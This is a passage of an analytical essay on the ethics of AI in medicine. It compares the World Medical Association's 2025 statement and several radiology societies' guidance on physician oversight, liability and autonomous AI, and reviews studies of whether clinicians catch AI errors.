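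Sorting a queue is hard to regard as administration rather than clinical care when a patient with a collapsed lung can deteriorate within the hour, even if the output shapes a worklist and not a treatment.

The preamble provides a better basis for allowing AI to sort images by urgency, since it lets AI perform specific, well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, and sorting is a fairly well-defined task. But the definition of physician-in-the-loop covers "all" outputs, which conflicts with the preamble, and the WMA did not indicate which passage takes precedence.

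The most workable reading relies on a third passage, which reserves diagnosis, indication (whether a treatment is warranted) and therapy for physicians. AI could then act alone in the steps before those decisions, as long as a physician still makes them for every patient. This would allow the triage tool but not a tool that reported x-rays as normal and removed them from the queue, even if it ran on the same software, because no physician would make the diagnosis. *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*, the World Medical Association's press release on the statement, gives this reading a little support. It extends the physician's authority to outputs "influencing diagnosis, treatment, or care decisions", though a broad view of "care decisions" would also cover the triage tool's outputs.

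On this reading, physicians supervise the tool as a whole instead of each output. The WMA also asks for a way to track AI recommendations against final clinical decisions. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 images show an emergency, and the tool misses two of these and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. A physician who spot-checked 100 of the roughly 3,600 unflagged images each day would find a missed emergency about once every 18 days. If the network instead tracked the tool's rankings against all the radiologists' final reports, it would find nearly all the missed emergencies, usually the same day and with little extra work. A network whose tool removed images from the queue could not do this and would have to rely on spot checks.

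Tracking finds missed cases only after patients have waited, so the tool's settings matter too. In *Manual de Buenas Prácticas para la Inteligencia Artificial en Medicina*, the handbook of Spain's medical colleges, Moya García, Ibeas and colleagues advise that triage software should err on the side of urgency, because a false alarm may be ethically preferable to missing a vulnerable patient. They also want institutions to debate the criteria for priority openly, since a system that optimizes resources can ration care without anyone having decided to. The Porto text has nothing this specific about triage.

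### Final responsibility and shared liability

The WMA insists that the physician always has final responsibility and accountability for a patient's diagnosis and treatment. In the statement's section on liability, it wants accountability to be "shared and proportional", reflecting what each party did in designing, deploying or using the AI tool, and not to default to a single actor. These positions seem to conflict, because if final responsibility always lies with the physician, it has defaulted to a single actor.

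The best way to reconcile them is to separate professional responsibility from legal liability. A physician answers to the patient and the licensing board for the decision, and cannot excuse a careless one by blaming the software. Who pays for an injury depends on who contributed to it. Medicine already treats other products this way. A surgeon is responsible for deciding to implant an artificial hip and for how the operation goes, but the manufacturer may have to pay if the hip was defective.

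In *La Asociación Médica Mundial ante el uso de la inteligencia artificial*, Verdú (2026), a retired professor of forensic medicine in Valencia, similarly takes the statement to mean that AI does not remove the physician's professional responsibility and that legal liability cannot fall on physicians alone. Moya García and colleagues' handbook divides responsibility more clearly, leaving the final decision to the physician, governance to the institution, and the product's quality and safety to the supplier. They add that nobody can ask physicians to answer for what they can neither understand nor control.

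However, the distinction between responsibility and liability is an interpretation, because the WMA uses "accountability" in both passages. A developer's lawyer could quote the first passage in court as the profession's view that the physician is ultimately answerable.

The reading also leaves some hard cases open. A physician may review an output properly and still accept an error that no reasonable colleague would have caught. If an employer allows 20 seconds per case, it isn't clear how much of the responsibility should move to the employer, or whether the physician should have refused to work that way. With the triage tool, a patient with a collapsed lung may deteriorate at the back of the queue before anyone opens the image, in which case no physician has made a decision to be responsible for. The 2019 text would have made the developer liable for the inaccurate ranking, and also the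 hospital if it had required the tool. The Porto text leaves the division of liability to national law.

### What patients can expect

The WMA wrote that patients "should" learn about the role of AI in their care "where possible", and in the next clause that they "must" be informed about AI systems' limitations and potential for error. A physician can hardly explain how a tool might be wrong without revealing its use, so the second clause makes the first stronger than it looks. Physicians who read only the clause on informed consent will probably think disclosure is optional.

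That clause also introduces "consent for governance". Where it is impractical for patients to fully understand the technology, consent may extend to "justified trust" in physicians, institutions and regulators to protect them. Airline passengers similarly board a plane without understanding its engines because they know that inspectors and trained pilots do.

The idea has some merit, because a hospital may run dozens of AI tools, and a separate conversation about each would tire patients without informing them. Its weakness is that it applies when full technical comprehension is impractical, which is nearly always the case, and informed consent never required such comprehension. Patients agree to anesthesia without knowing the pharmacology, provided that they hear about the risks and alternatives. If being unable to understand a neural network is enough to replace that conversation, the exception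 could cover almost every use of AI.

Trust is also justified only if somebody checks the tools. Consent for governance would mean little for a tool that no regulator has reviewed and the hospital has not tested. In a defensible version, the hospital would tell patients that it uses AI, who tests it and how well it performs, and would keep individual conversations for tools that could change an important decision. Moya García and colleagues also warn against "consent by fatigue" through long forms nobody understands. They propose explaining what the AI does and why, its risks, and the alternatives.

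Patients may also refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment "where feasible". This goes further than the AMA, which offers only an additional review by a clinician. If AI is too deeply built into the system for a patient to refuse it, the patient's data must remain "anonymous and non-traceable". This privacy protection doesn't help a patient who refuses because the tool might get the diagnosis wrong. It also cannot apply to the care itself, because the result has to reach that patient's record, so it presumably concerns later uses such as training. In 2019 the World Medical Association warned that anonymization was not enough, since an algorithm could identify an individual in a large data set from as few as three data points.

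Under the statement, patients can dispute an AI recommendation they believe is wrong and seek redress, including when an insurer uses AI to decide on coverage. The WMA did not say who should hear these disputes.

### Skills, incidents and data about clinicians

The right to a human-only assessment depends on physicians still being able to make one. The WMA therefore requires that delegating tasks to AI not erode the skills physicians need for safety-critical care or for periods when AI is unavailable. It suggests refresher training with simulations, periodic practice and written procedures for system failures. A radiology department could comply by scheduling some sessions without AI, which would slow its work. The WMA says physicians "must" maintain their core expertise but employers only "should" support them, even though employers control the schedule.

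The WMA wants physicians to be "empowered" to report incidents and question outcomes. This is closer to a protection than a duty, and the WMA does not specify who should receive the reports. The tracking requirement, which the AMA's policy lacks, may do more for safety because it would preserve a record of what the tool recommended.

The most detailed of the statement's less familiar provisions covers data about clinicians. AI systems can record physicians' keystrokes, voices, working speed and prescribing patterns. Employers may use such data in identifiable form only for clinical, educational or quality-improvement purposes that the clinicians know about and have agreed to. They may not use it to penalize clinicians or set unrealistic quotas, and any secondary use, such as commercial analytics or administrative oversight, needs separate consent and ethical review. These terms are firmer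 than the ones on telling patients about AI, which are qualified by "where possible". The WMA extends the same safeguards to patients' data under its Declaration of Taipei on health databases. The current version of that declaration dates from 2016, and the WMA has been revising it since April 2025, according to its *Activity Report to the 232nd WMA Council Session* (2026).

Physicians have good reason to fear surveillance, but the data it collects may also be the best evidence of whether they review AI output. The criticism of Cigna's denials rested on timing data of this kind. If a hospital's logs showed a physician approving hundreds of AI-written reports at two seconds each, the Porto rules would hinder the hospital from using those logs to discipline the physician. Aggregated data would still be available and could show that a whole department has too little time, but it would not identify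 the one physician who never reviews the reports. An exception for serious risks to patients would have been sensible.

The WMA also opposes making the use of AI a condition of "licensure, participation, or reimbursement". This protects physicians from an insurer that would pay only for scans read with its preferred software. But the position may become outdated if trials show that a cancer screening program finds more tumors with AI. The program's funder could then reasonably require AI, as funders already require suitable equipment. The 2019 approach, which allowed mandates but made whoever imposed them liable, seems better suited to that case. The clause also appears in the recommendations to health care facilities, which do not issue licenses.

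### From Porto to national practice

The WMA cannot sanction physicians, hospitals or developers who depart from the statement. *World Medical Association undermines conscience rights*, an article on the commentary site BioEdge, calls the association "largely toothless" but notes that people around the world use its policies as a benchmark in ethical debates. A WMA text becomes binding when a body with legal power adopts it. Germany's state chambers of physicians, to which every doctor there must belong, have adopted the Declaration of Geneva's pledge as the opening of their professional codes.

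The AI statement has not had comparable success so far. In its April 2026 report, the World Medical Association (WMA) listed its AI work since Porto, which included preparing for a conference in Madrid and helping the Ethiopian Medical Association find a speaker. The list does not mention any check on whether members had adopted the statement. In Japan, a committee of the Japan Medical Association (2026) devoted a chapter of its report on clinical AI to the WMA statement and Japan's AI law, which at least brings the text to the attention of people who write national guidance.

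German physicians went their own way within seven months, although the German Medical Association holds the post of WMA treasurer. In May 2026 the German Medical Assembly voted 208 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution proposed by Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues (2026), in *Ärztliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz von KI*. It departs from the Porto text on three points:

- Autonomous AI decisions without a physician's approval are impermissible, with no allowance for well-defined tasks. The duty to review covers decisions with direct diagnostic or therapeutic consequences, and not every output.
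- Physicians should not be liable for malfunctions or systemic errors in AI, which is close to the WMA's position of 2019.
- Patients have a right to a second opinion from a physician without AI, and the resolution does not add "where feasible".

The German wording on review is clearer than the WMA's and would probably allow the triage tool, as long as changing the order of a queue does not count as a direct consequence. The right to an AI-free opinion will be hard to honor once AI is built into the scanner. Rubenbauer and colleagues asked the legislature to write all these requirements into the law on medical devices and on statutory health insurance, so the vote itself binds German physicians no more than the WMA's Porto statement does.

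A national association can enforce the statement only if it has the legal power to do so, and a government can take that power away. Hungary moved ethical oversight of physicians from the Hungarian Medical Chamber to a body under government control and ended compulsory membership of the chamber. The World Medical Association (WMA) wrote to the prime minister, issued a press release and joined a meeting with the interior minister in Budapest in January 2026. The minister offered to let the chamber set up an ethics committee again. The WMA replied that compulsory membership should also be restored.

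## The radiology societies' ethics statements

Most of the AI devices that the FDA has authorized are for medical imaging. The agency's list had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, and 76% of them, or roughly 1,230, were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The share was the same at the end of March, when radiology had 1,164 of the 1,524 entries, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. Radiology's share of all medical AI is probably smaller, because much of the software that works on text is exempt from device regulation.

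Radiologists also had a personal reason to think about AI early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon outperform them. He later predicted that radiologists would shift to more cognitive work from perceptual work that "a highly trained pigeon" could probably do. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, an ethics paper from 2020, largely accepts the milder prediction, with software searching hundreds of CT images for lung nodules and radiologists deciding which ones matter.

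### The 2019 multi-society statement

Seven societies issued a joint statement on the ethics of AI in 2019. They included the American College of Radiology (ACR), the European Society of Radiology (ESR), the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the Canadian Association of Radiologists. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019) is a condensed version of the statement. Its authors included patient advocates, a philosophy professor and attorneys.

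The societies held that radiologists remain ultimately responsible for patient care, while the people who design and operate an AI tool remain accountable for the tool. They also held that developers should have to meet the same "do no harm" standard as physicians. The societies did not divide legal liability among these parties because they thought the law was still changing.

The societies also said that radiologists have a duty to use patients' data for the good of patients and the public, and never in ways that harm or discriminate against patients. They wanted the profession to block the use of images and algorithms for financial gain unless patients and the public also benefit. The demand was relevant in 2019 because companies were competing to buy labeled scans from hospitals.

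Most of the practical content is a list of about 20 questions that anyone putting a tool into use should be able to answer. Some are about bias, such as who labeled the training images and what bias the labeling might have introduced. Geis and colleagues note that bias in radiology can come from the equipment as well as from patients' sex, ethnicity or income, because small differences in scanning technique change the raw image. Another question is how the department will notify patients about the use of their data. The weakness of this format is that a department can satisfy it with poor answers.

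The societies were cautious about explainability. In 2019, models that were easier to explain usually performed worse, and Geis and colleagues worried that too much openness could expose private data or help attackers. As a more practical safeguard, they suggested a mechanism that stops a tool and alerts a person when its output changes or its certainty drops below a set level.

Geis and colleagues did not rule out autonomous AI. They expected radiologists and machines to reach conclusions together, and the machine to be right in some disagreements. They said departments should decide in advance when not to let a tool act alone. They thought automation bias would be worst where radiologists read very quickly, and in poor areas where no local radiologist could overrule the software.

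### The Australian and New Zealand principles

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) published eight draft principles in February 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR proposes ethical guidelines for AI*. The final version had nine, and its principle on decisions used "responsibility" instead of "liability". In 2022 the college consulted on a revision that kept all nine. Vaile and Fernando (2022) responded for the Australian Privacy Foundation, a civil society group, with an annotated copy of the college's draft, *Draft RANZCR position statement*.

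| Principle | What the college's 2022 draft asks in a reading room |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Put patient safety and quality of care first, and use tools that have evidence behind them |
| 2. Privacy and protection of data | Send patients' data elsewhere only with their consent, an ethics board's approval or legal authority, and make data for AI research impossible to re-identify |
| 3. Avoidance of bias | Use tools whose training data represent the department's patients, and take particular care with groups for whom nobody has shown that the tool works |
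| 4. Transparency and explainability | Be able to interpret the basis for a result, and weigh the potential for bias |
| 5. Application of human values | Weigh a tool's risks against its benefits for specific groups, and consider the patient's own values |
| 6. Decision-making on diagnosis and treatment | Leave final decisions about care to a discussion between doctor and patient |
| 7. Teamwork | Understand what each member of the team contributes, including those with new technical skills |
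| 8. Responsibility for decisions made | Accept the main responsibility for the patient's care, and record in advance what the hospital and manufacturer share |
| 9. Governance | Have accountable oversight of how the department introduces, uses and monitors AI |

Developers have duties too. When they market a tool, they must describe its training data and the setting in which they tested it.

Some of the principles suit a clinic better than a reading room, where radiologists interpret scans and may never meet the patient. Patients usually have the discussion in principle 6 with the doctor who ordered the scan, who may not know that the radiologist used AI. Principle 4 is difficult to apply because no radiologist can trace how a deep learning model with millions of parameters found a fracture. A strict reading of it would exclude most modern imaging AI.

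Principle 8 is the most useful addition to the 2019 joint statement, because it requires the parties to agree on how they share responsibility before anything goes wrong. The privacy foundation disliked it. Vaile and Fernando argued that doctors might rely on output they do not understand if they assume someone else is responsible for it, and that patients who sue would face a "legal morass". The risk is real, but an injured patient is probably better off with a written division of responsibility than with three parties blaming each other. The foundation's criticism of principle 2 is harder to answer. Like the WMA in 2019, the foundation doubted that anonymization reliably protects patients.

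RANZCR intended the principles to guide later standards of practice, and it has since added AI standards as chapter 9 of its *Standards of Practice for Clinical Radiology Version 11.2*. A hospital or disciplinary body is more likely to consult that document, which describes competent radiology in general, than a statement of ethics.

### The 2024 statement by five societies

In January 2024, RANZCR issued a longer statement with the ACR, the ESR, the RSNA and the Canadian association, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). It is mainly a guide for people who have to choose, install and check software.

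The societies say developers should start from a clinical need rather than the data they have, and involve clinicians before spending much money. Developers should also report a range of expected performance rather than a single accuracy figure, and disclose the conditions in which the tool fails. If nobody can explain how a model produces its results, the societies want stronger evidence that it works, including tests at other hospitals. This approach is much more workable than the fourth principle of RANZCR, which signed the societies' statement.

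Departments should test a tool on local patients, set up a group to oversee AI, train new staff as they arrive, and re-evaluate performance. The key statements call for re-evaluating every model at least once a year, but the summary just above them calls only for a yearly check on whether an assessment is needed.

Brady and colleagues say radiologists should learn where each tool tends to fail and watch for both accepting wrong output and dismissing correct output. They also share the WMA's concern about lost skills.

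The societies repeated the 2019 position on final responsibility and added that liability "may extend" to the developer and the hospital when care falls below the accepted standard. They did not say when it should. They were also less definite than RANZCR about patient data, describing informed, opt-out and presumed consent as different balances between patients' autonomy and the benefit to society. They pointed out that hospital archives reflect past inequities, which a model trained on those archives can reproduce. They knew of no simple way to find every such bias, but held physicians and data scientists responsible for looking for them.

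### New guidance in 2026

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) wants the government to take over some of the work that Brady and colleagues left to departments. Its position paper *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that every new tool needs its own monitoring system, which adds to busy clinicians' workload. The college proposes a single national system through which clinicians could report errors and receive warnings from other hospitals. It also wants the device regulator to review tools after significant changes and vendors to describe their training data, and it calls for a national deliberation on liability.

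The Royal College of Radiologists was firmer about responsibility in draft guidance later that year, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*. Radiologists would keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting an image whether or not they used AI, and would have to verify any report written by a language model. Trainees should be able to interpret a scan before seeing the AI's marks, so the draft favors marks that a viewer can switch off over marks burned into the image.

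The final guidance came out in October 2026 and replaced the 2021 edition. The college wrote it for reporting radiographers and sonographers as well as radiologists, according to Latest Health News' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2026). The person who checks the AI in Britain therefore does not have to be a physician, whereas the AMA and WMA require one.

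In the United States, the ACR's council approved the college's first practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter for Imaging* (2026). A practice parameter describes what the college considers good practice in an area of radiology. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the college also launched an accreditation program in December for facilities that use AI.

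### Example: a tool that flags brain bleeds

Suppose a hospital with four CT scanners performs 1,000 emergency head scans a month, and 100 of them show bleeding inside the skull. A vendor offers FDA-cleared software that flags suspected bleeds so a radiologist reads those scans first.

Under the 2024 statement, the department should first check whether it has a problem to solve. If radiologists already read every emergency head scan within ten minutes, faster sorting will achieve little. If scans showing bleeds wait an average of 50 minutes to be read, the department can set a goal, such as 20 minutes, and judge the tool against it. The department should also budget for integration, training and monitoring, which together usually cost more than the license.

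An FDA-cleared AI tool may not work on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. Ideally, the radiology department would test it on a sample of its own old scans. If that is not feasible, the department should at least compare its scanners, scanning protocols and patients with those in the vendor's tests. A children's hospital, for example, should be very cautious about a tool tested only on adults.

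If the local test confirms the vendor's figures, the tool flags 95% of scans with a bleed and 5% of scans without one. In a month, it will flag 95 of the 100 scans with a bleed and 45 of the 900 without, so about two flags in three will be correct. Among outpatients, perhaps one scan in 100 shows a bleed. For every 1,000 outpatient scans, the tool would produce nine or ten correct flags and about 50 false ones, so only one flag in six would be correct.

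Brady and colleagues suggest limiting some tools to groups in which the disease is common, such as running a collapsed-lung detector only on inpatients, because radiologists lose patience with false alarms. This advice has a drawback for brain bleeds. Outpatient scans usually wait longest, so an early flag might help most when an outpatient has an unexpected bleed. Before deciding, the department should compare the minutes saved for each group as well as the proportion of correct flags.

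The department should also estimate how many bleeds radiologists and the tool would find together. If radiologists originally caught 97 of 100 bleeds and the tool caught two of the three they missed, together they would find 99. That is a best case, because it assumes that radiologists accept every correct flag and that no wrong output misleads them. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

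Brady and colleagues also advise collecting "WOW cases", impressive finds that show colleagues the value of the tool. They would base the final decision on the balance between correct flags and the number and value of these cases. Yet elsewhere they criticize developers for selectively presenting their software's best diagnoses. A few impressive finds are poor evidence for buying a tool, even though they may persuade reluctant radiologists to use it.

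Next, the department has to decide who sees the flags. Many systems send them to the hospital's image archive, where emergency doctors may act on them without knowing how often the tool is wrong. In its draft, the RCR prefers moving the scan up the radiologist's worklist for an urgent reading and letting the radiologist decide whether to send a critical alert. This seems sensible when a third of the flags are false, provided a radiologist is on duty.

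The 2024 statement also has a useful method for assessing errors. For each kind, the department should ask how often it happens, whether anyone will notice and correct it, and what happens to the patient if they don't. False alarms are common here, but the radiologist discovers them on opening the scan, and other patients wait a little longer. A missed bleed is rarer but worse, because nobody knows about it until the radiologist reaches that scan in the queue.

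Once the tool is running, the department can compare its flags with the radiologists' final reports. Suppose a software upgrade on one scanner reduces the share of bleeds the tool detects from 95% to 75% on that scanner. Missed bleeds across the hospital rise from about five a month to ten, which could be chance. On the affected scanner they rise from about one to six, which is very unlikely to be chance. An annual check might find the problem eleven months late, after the tool had missed about 55 extra bleeds and left those patients in the ordinary queue.

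Agreement with radiologists is an imperfect measure of the tool's accuracy. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the case counts as a success, and if radiologists start deferring to the tool, agreement rises even though accuracy is falling. An independent second reading of a sample of scans would catch some of these problems. The department should also track scans the tool failed to process, retest it after each new version, and decide beforehand who can switch it off.

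The radiology societies judged that a continuous monitoring system would be too expensive for most institutions to build. They cited a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI's accuracy.

### Whether AI may report a scan alone

None of the societies currently supports letting AI report scans without human oversight in routine practice. They differ on whether better evidence could change that.

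The ACR and RSNA at first asked the FDA to hold off on creating a regulatory pathway for autonomous imaging AI. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they objected even to tools that would only identify normal scans or rule out critical diseases, because no research-based criteria could show that such tools work across hospitals.

By 2024 both societies and the ESR, whose board Adrian Brady chaired, had jointly signed conditions for autonomous AI. They wanted stringent performance standards, continuous monitoring, and a quick way to turn the system off. To find faults sooner than monitoring would, they also suggested checking whether each new scan resembles the training data, or comparing several models' answers. Regulators in some markets had already approved a few autonomous tools, but Brady and colleagues suspected that decisions based on images, including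 declaring a scan normal, would need human supervision "for some time".

The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) is the most open to a future role for autonomous AI. In January 2026 it called autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" in the UK, but said it could eventually play a greater role in diagnosis and pointed to large British trials. The RCR says regulators should require more evidence for tools that are more autonomous or whose output can affect patients more, but it has not said how much evidence would be enough.

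RANZCR takes the strictest position. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) advocates keeping a human in the loop, and in a post a month later, RANZCR (2024) insisted on human involvement in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". Taken literally, this rules out autonomous reporting whatever trials show. According to a column in RANZCR's *Inside News December 2025* (2025), AI will inevitably become more capable, but radiologists will still supervise it and overrule it where needed because they understand the clinical context better.

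That argument is strongest for complicated scans, where old images, blood tests and the patient's history can change the interpretation. It is weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a screening x-ray is normal. It is also weaker in places without radiologists, as with the tuberculosis screening that the WHO allows. Brady and colleagues called for a balance between access and quality in such places, but did not specify what it should be.

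### The charge that radiologists are protecting their jobs

Radiologists earn their living by reading scans, so they have a financial interest in a rule that a radiologist must read every scan. Critics could cite *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021*, a report on a meeting of radiology societies, which is subtitled "A more visible radiologist can never be replaced by AI". They could also cite the 2024 statement, which advises radiologists to "stay relevant" by using their skills to promote safe AI, and warns that hospitals with AI might invest less in training subspecialists.

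The societies reply that oversight is meant to protect patients and that they want more AI. According to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*, John Slavotinek, then RANZCR's president, said that AI could free up specialists' time and help end backlogs, but that doctors were still responsible for keeping the tools safe. Other evidence suggests that the profession is not trying to keep AI out. The RSNA has run public competitions for AI developers and helped build a large open database of COVID-19 scans. In Britain, 78% of RCR members who answered a quick survey supported AI in their specialty.

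The economic threat has also been small so far. In the RCR's 2024 census, 56% of radiology departments reported that AI had no effect on their workload and 37% that it had increased it, so at most 7% saw a reduction. The college also cites a poll it commissioned in which 80% of the public supported some use of AI in radiology, provided there was enough clinical oversight. The poll shows that patients want oversight, but not that they would insist on it if trials found autonomous reading to be safer.

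Even a self-interested radiology society could welcome AI as an assistant, because an assistant leaves the radiologist in charge. A better test of self-interest is whether the society would accept autonomous reading if the evidence supported it. The RCR passes in principle, because it ties autonomy to evidence and supports research that could show its members are unnecessary for some tasks. RANZCR is harder to defend against the charge of self-interest, because it rules out in advance the evidence that would count against its position. The societies would have a stronger case if they named an error rate, relative to radiologists' own, at which they would let software report a normal chest x-ray alone.

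## Experiments on whether physicians catch AI errors

The physician-in-the-loop rule protects patients only if the physician notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether physicians notice by giving them deliberately wrong advice on simulated cases. They have also compared physicians working with and without AI in real clinics, with more encouraging results.

According to the research review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software auditing, automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. A radiologist might call back a healthy woman because of a false mark, or pass over a tumor because the software did not mark it.

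### Wrong advice on medical images

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The product did not exist, and the researchers controlled its suggestions. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

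| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how many AI errors readers would miss in practice, because no department would keep a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. Such frequent errors should have made the readers more cautious, so a good tool's rare errors may be harder to catch.

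Very experienced readers did better in a smaller 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each group made only 30 readings of these scans with AI and 30 without, so the finding is tentative. Perhaps the result differs from Dratsch's because an expert can check the spot the AI marked on a blood vessel, whereas a BI-RADS category doesn't show where to look.

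*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring figures, from a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. Pathologists were less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. Only 12 of the 32 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. These numbers are low mainly because the AI was wrong only 120 times, and the 12 cases are 10% of those errors. Hospitals need to know both the overall rate of harm and the rate per AI error, because an update can change how often a tool is wrong without changing how well physicians catch its errors.

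### Wrong advice from a language model

Training might make physicians more skeptical of AI than the mammogram readers in 2023, who had little experience of it. A 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

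Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. The gap was 18.3 points for the physicians' top-choice diagnosis, according to AI-Rx, a health care newsletter. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

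AI-Rx wrongly attributes the drop to "AI exposure". Both groups had AI, so the trial measured the effect of bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the training helped somewhat. But the training clearly didn't make the physicians reliable reviewers, which is a problem for medical associations that recommend training as a safeguard.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then saw a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician judged that a source supported the model's answer, the chance of switching to a correct answer rose from 34% to 77%, but the chance of resisting a wrong one fell from 92% to 35%.

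The physicians rated the sources themselves, and those who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources generously, so the figures don't prove that citations caused the over-reliance. They still cast doubt on the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can review, because looking at a citation may only make a physician more confident in a mistake.

Other attempts to make physicians more skeptical have also had disappointing results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased AI recommendations. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that clinicians reading chest x-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

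### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Catching errors takes skill, and physicians may lose skills they stop practicing. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight suspected polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using such software in late 2021. It compared only procedures done without AI, from about three months before the software arrived and three months after.

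In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% after, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is equivalent to finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

The weakness of this study is that it was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave this reason for caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Workload is one possible explanation. The centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The researchers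 accounted for patients' age and sex, but this doesn't rule out fatigue.

However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study as a reassuring signal that doctors may learn from the software over time.

The Polish result justifies continuing to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't reliably show how much skill they lose. Even if the whole drop is real, patients could be better off with AI if it finds more adenomas than the doctors now miss on their own. The lost skill would matter when the software failed or when a doctor had to notice something it had missed.

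### Breast screening with AI in Sweden

AI has done best in trials that gave it a specific task in an established routine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this routine or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

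ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports earlier results in which the AI arrangement reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. Reducing two readings per woman by 44% leaves about 1.1, so a single radiologist read the mammograms of roughly nine women in ten.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore concern interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, 2026).

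ecancer, an oncology news site, describes this as a 12% reduction. But the rates correspond to about 82 cancers against 93, a gap that chance could easily produce. The safer conclusion is that screening with AI was no worse on this measure and needed far less of radiologists' time. The evidence of better detection is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service.

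MASAI tested how well radiologists and AI performed together, not whether radiologists caught planted errors. It is still the best evidence that the combination can work well, though it comes from one country's screening program. Its design is also in some tension with the WMA's physician-in-the-loop rule, because the software determined which women got a second reader.

### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

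Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had AI review clinicians' work instead of the other way around. Its tool, AI Consult, ran in the background while clinicians filled in patients' records. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a possible serious error. Clinicians could ignore the warnings.

In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI, which made the tool's underlying model, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Clinicians acted on enough of the red warnings only after Penda coached them and tracked their responses.

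The study's reviewers judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes could make care look better than it was. The study also found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better, but a study of ordinary primary care would need to be very large to find one, since most patients recover anyway.

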